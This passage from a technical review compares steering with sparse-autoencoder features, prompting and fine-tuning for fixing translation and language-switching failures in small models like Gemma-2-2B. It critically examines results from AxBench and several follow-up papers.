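| Feature 2291 doubled | 77.98 | 10.42% |
| Fine-tuned on 20,000 random pairs | 82.49 | 3.62% |

Steering achieved about half of fine-tuning's COMET gain and about 56% of its reduction in hallucinations. On 900 sentences, fine-tuning left about 33 unfaithful outputs and steering left about 94. Fine-tuning was also short: with 512 pairs per weight update, one pass through 20,000 pairs took about 39 updates.

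Much of fine-tuning's advantage over steering may come from getting the model to translate more often, although fine-tuning can also teach the model better Chinese, while steering can only start the task. If the whole COMET gain came from the outputs that stopped being unfaithful, those outputs improved by similar amounts with both methods, about 57 points each with fine-tuning and 50 with steering.

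Wu and colleagues doubled one feature at a time in this comparison, and multiplying by a larger factor or changing several features together might have worked better. They tested the fine-tuned model only on Chinese, whereas doubling the feature helped with four target languages.

Wu and colleagues also report no test of different wording or an added example in the prompt for Gemma-2-2B-IT. Small changes of wording made a large difference for PaLM, and so did a single example for Llama 2, so adding an example to the prompt might fix the same failures as doubling feature 2291.

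### The cost of steering while the model runs

Wu and colleagues call direct steering impractical for deployment because of its computational overhead. They don't measure the overhead, and the two papers they cite for it are about model editing. A rough calculation suggests that steering with one known feature adds little computation. Computing the feature's activation takes 2,304 multiplications per token, and adding the right multiple of its decoder direction takes another 2,304. A model with two billion parameters needs around two billion multiplications per token, so steering increases the total by about two millionths.

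Running a full SAE at all 26 layers would roughly double the computation, since each SAE's encoder and decoder have about 38 million entries apiece. Researchers need to run full SAEs to search for features, but not to use a feature they have already found.

### Choosing training data with the features

Instead of steering, Wu and colleagues used the features to choose training data for Gemma-2-2B-IT itself, as they did for the larger models. From the same pool of 100,000 pairs, they chose 20,000 in four ways:

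- *Random*: any pairs.
- *High quality*: the pairs with the best COMET scores.
- *High loss*: good translations that the model finds hardest to predict.
- *Feature-based*: good translations on which the model's own translation features are least active.

| Selection | COMET | Hallucination rate | Unfaithful outputs in 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.49 | 3.62% | about 33 |
| High quality | 83.32 | 2.12% | about 19 |
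| High loss | 82.14 | 4.32% | about 39 |
| Feature-based | 83.37 | 0.90% | about 8 |

The difference of 0.05 COMET points between the feature-based and high-quality selections is far too small to matter. Nearly all the improvement over random pairs comes from choosing good translations, which doesn't require an SAE.

Selection using the features led to about 25 fewer unfaithful outputs than random selection, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. It led to about 11 fewer than high-quality selection, which is roughly twice the standard error, so that difference is probably real but not certain. Wu and colleagues found a similar difference in Llama-3.2-1B using that model's own features, with a hallucination rate of 2.39% against 4.21%, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

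Feature-based selection reached a COMET score of 83.68 with half of the pool, compared with 83.58 for the whole pool. The 0.10 difference is too small to support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the selected half is more effective than the full set, but it does suggest that the other half added little. Even 20,000 high-quality pairs, a fifth of the pool, came within 0.26 points of the full set.

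High-loss pairs did worse than random ones, so training on difficult sentences isn't enough. But it's unclear whether the useful sentences are the ones the model fails to recognise as translation tasks. Feature 2291 is active on most general text, and sentences that activate such features weakly may be unusual in some other way. A good control would be to select pairs that weakly activate common features with no effect on translation.

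### AxBench

The best-known comparison of steering with prompting isn't about translation. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested ways of making Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B bring a given concept into their answers. The model receives an ordinary instruction and has to carry it out while working in the concept, which might be the Golden Gate Bridge. Another language model rates the result 0, 1 or 2 for its use of the concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean

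score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a rating of 0 on anything makes the score 0. A method therefore gets no credit for forcing the concept into an answer that ignores the instruction. The main results, averaged over 500 concepts and two layers of each model, were:

| Method | What it does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds a written instruction to include the concept | 0.894 |
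| LoReFT | Trains a small correction to the model's internal activity | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Trains small matrices that modify the weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to detect the concept and steer towards it | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | Adds the average difference between activity with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| SAE | Adds the decoder direction of a feature labelled with the concept | 0.165 |

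Prompting beat SAE steering on 94.5% of the concepts, counting each tie as half a win. Its advantage also grew with model size, as the prompting score rose from about 0.71 in the smaller model to 1.07 in the larger one while the SAE score stayed at about 0.16. If the same holds for translation, steering will be most useful in small models that follow instructions poorly.

These scores can't be applied directly to translation. The SAE method had to introduce a concept that the prompt didn't mention, whereas doubling feature 2291 strengthens a request that the prompt already contains. The SAE method also relied on labels from Neuronpedia, which can be poor guides to what a feature does. But when the researchers instead used labelled examples to find the feature that best detected each concept, the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157.

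### Better choices of features

Two replies argue that AxBench underrates SAEs because it steers with the wrong features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, select features by their effect on the output. They take the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction promotes most, strongly amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience,", and compute

output score = (1 − r/V)·p, after amplification minus before

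Here r is the rank of the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, p is its probability, and V is the vocabulary size. A feature for the word "hair" scored 0.81, and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. A feature that responds to the word "primary" scored almost zero. Steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

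Steering with only high-scoring features scored 0.546 on AxBench at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, close to LoRA's 0.602 but about half of prompting's 1.075. Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, measured against the scores AxBench reported. Their own unfiltered features scored 0.293 at this layer, so filtering less than doubled the score, and at layer 31 it raised the score by only about a fifth. Each AxBench concept also comes from the label of one feature, so removing a feature removes its concept from the test, and the average covers only concepts that are easier to steer.

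Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the Neuronpedia labels with tags that users had given Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They compared each feature's activity on the posts with the tags, and for each forum kept the 50 best matches that also passed a low threshold on the output score. They then chose a strength for each feature from 20 values. In Gemma-2-9B, features from several forums steered about as well as LoRA, but not as well as prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used one strength for every feature, but the AxBench study describes choosing it separately for each concept, so tuning the strength probably doesn't explain the improvement. Their method finds topics that have good features, so it doesn't help someone who needs a particular behaviour and can't find a feature for it.

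Steering with more features does not always work better. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, ranked features by how differently they respond to wanted and unwanted outputs, then steered with the top 100 to 1,500 on tasks that did not include translation. Success levelled off or fell as they added more features. Replacing half of the top 100 with random lower-ranked features sometimes worked better than using the original 100. They suggest that an SAE can split one concept into several similar features, only some of which rank highly. Adding close neighbours of the best features raised the success rate in all 24 of their comparisons, but by less than two percentage points in 19 of them.

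These results give little reason to think that amplifying all 45 translation features would work much better than amplifying one. The output score may not help to choose among them, because features in the middle layers, which include 2291 and 3517, tend to score low on it.

### Steering and prompting together

Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, compare steering with prompting on translation. They ask the model to translate an English sentence and specify the target language either in words or by adding the decoder direction of an SAE feature for German, Spanish, French, Japanese or Chinese. This tests only the language half of the two-signal account, because the prompt always asks for a translation.

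| Base model, average of five languages | Right language: prompting | Right language: steering | BLEU: prompting | BLEU: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 98.4% | 95.8% | 30.9 | 9.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | 91.4% | 34.8 | 11.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.8% | 90.6% | 30.7 | 14.8 |

Steering produced the intended language almost as reliably as naming it in the prompt, and far more reliably than an older method that controls individual neurons, which averaged only 25%. The steering scores are somewhat inflated, though, because Zwirner and colleagues tried three features per layer for each language and reported the best one, apparently choosing and scoring it on the same 100 sentences.

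The steered models got low BLEU scores largely because they usually translated the sentence and then kept writing. After one German translation about a printable chip, the model wrote "English:" and made up more text about the chip. After a French one, it printed a long string of 2s. The researchers scored the first 128 tokens, so if a perfect translation takes up 40 of them, fewer than a third of the words and phrases in the output can match the reference. That is enough to explain most of the gap, but not all of it, because some of the published translations also contain mistakes, such as "Auf Montag" for "on Monday" in German. Cutting off the output after the translation would show how much steering itself lowers translation quality.

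Steering did better on question answering. Llama 3.1 8B received a passage and a question in English and had to answer in another language. Judging by the published percentages, an answer in the table counts as correct only if it is also in the right language.

| Target language | Method | In the right language | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Prompting | 36% | 27% |
| German | Steering | 38% | 27% |
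| German | Both | 84% | 60% |
| Spanish | Prompting | 29% | 18% |
| Spanish | Steering | 80% | 44% |
| Spanish | Both | 95% | 64% |
| Chinese | Prompting | 20% | 13% |
| Chinese | Steering | 82% | 46% |
| Chinese | Both | 96% | 55% |

The most telling result is for German, where prompting and steering together succeeded on 84% of the questions. If the two had worked independently, at least one would have succeeded on about 60%. Zwirner and colleagues suggest that the vector strengthens the model's response to the instruction. Wu and colleagues' results with feature 2291 fit the same pattern.

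The prompt was weak, however. It put the language instruction in brackets after the word "Answer", and the model had no instruction tuning. An instruction-tuned model, or one example in the prompt, might have closed much of the gap without steering. The tendency to keep writing also appears in sample answers from *Improving SAE-based Language Steering with Prompting in Large Language Models*, a shorter paper by the same group, where a correct Spanish answer is followed by "Answer:" and the same answer again.

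### Training a model to stay in one language

A model can also slip into another language for a single word, as when an English reply contains the Chinese word for "system". Deng, Wan and colleagues (2026) found in *SASFT* that the SAE feature for Chinese becomes more active just before such a switch. Subtracting the feature's direction at that point reduced switches to Chinese, while subtracting the English feature had little effect. They could do this only because they already knew where the switch would happen. They also argue that, because earlier layers carry the language signal too, subtracting at the last layer has to be drastic, which can harm the model's other abilities.

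They therefore added a penalty to fine-tuning. For text in any other language, the training loss becomes

loss = usual loss + λ·average of max(0, f − m)

where f is the Chinese feature's value before the SAE sets negative values to zero, m is its average value for the language of the text, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the feature averages −2 on English text and reaches 3 at some token, that token contributes a penalty of 5. The finished model needs neither an SAE nor any steering.

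Deng and colleagues tested this on five base models, with Chinese, Russian and Korean as the unwanted languages and two sizes of training set. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, the method cut unwanted switching by more than half in 23 of 30 tests. A simpler penalty, which lowers the probability of foreign tokens directly and needs no SAE, did so in eight. Most of the rates were already low. In Gemma-2-2B with the larger training set, for example, switching to Chinese fell from 0.74% of replies to 0.42%.

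The side effects were mixed but mostly small. Scores changed by between −1.2 and +0.9 BLEU points on a translation test, and by between −2.9 and +4.1 percentage points on the other benchmarks.

A similar penalty could train a model to keep its translation feature active when asked to translate. Neither Deng and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tried this. It may be harder than suppressing an unwanted feature, because strengthening the correct language's features reduced switching less than weakening the wrong language's features did.

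### What each method needs

The amounts of data in the table come from the studies of translation and are not minimum requirements.

| Method | Data | Computation | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer request | None | A few more tokens per request | Text only |
| Examples in the prompt | One to five translations | A longer prompt for every request | Text only |
| Steering with an SAE feature | About 100 pairs for the search, and more to test candidates | A search, then very little per token | Internal activity and a suitable SAE |
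| Steering attention heads | About 1,000 pairs | A search, then very little per token | Internal activity |
| Fine-tuning | 800 to 20,000 pairs | One training run, then nothing extra | The weights, or a provider that offers fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning on data chosen with features | A pool of 100,000 pairs | Running the pool through the model and SAEs, then training | The weights and suitable SAEs |

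Sia and colleagues trained a correction to a single layer on 800 pairs, so a model may need far fewer than 20,000 pairs to learn when to translate.

When steering needs an SAE, training it can take more resources than anything else. According to Zwirner and colleagues, Google stored about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22,500 terabytes) of internal activity to train the Gemma Scope SAEs. Few groups could do the same for a new model.

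Even with an SAE, someone has to find a layer and a strength that work. AxBench tried 14 strengths for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen generated 400 replies per feature, 20 at each of 20 strengths, though their procedure usually took less than a day on one high-end GPU. Zwirner and colleagues found that halving their usual strength sharply reduced both language accuracy and BLEU, while raising it by half did no harm.

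Much stronger steering does cause damage. In Arad and colleagues' example, the "hair" feature worked well at moderate strength but made the model repeat "hair" over and over at high strength. In AxBench, every increase in strength made the answers less relevant to the instruction, with every steering method tested. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as controlled damage to the model and consider it more useful for research than for production.

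Fine-tuning can also damage a model, and Wu and colleagues don't report whether theirs could still hold a conversation or summarise a text after training on translations. Steering has an advantage because an operator can switch it on only for translation requests. LoRA offers much the same flexibility, since its small matrices can stay separate from the original weights.
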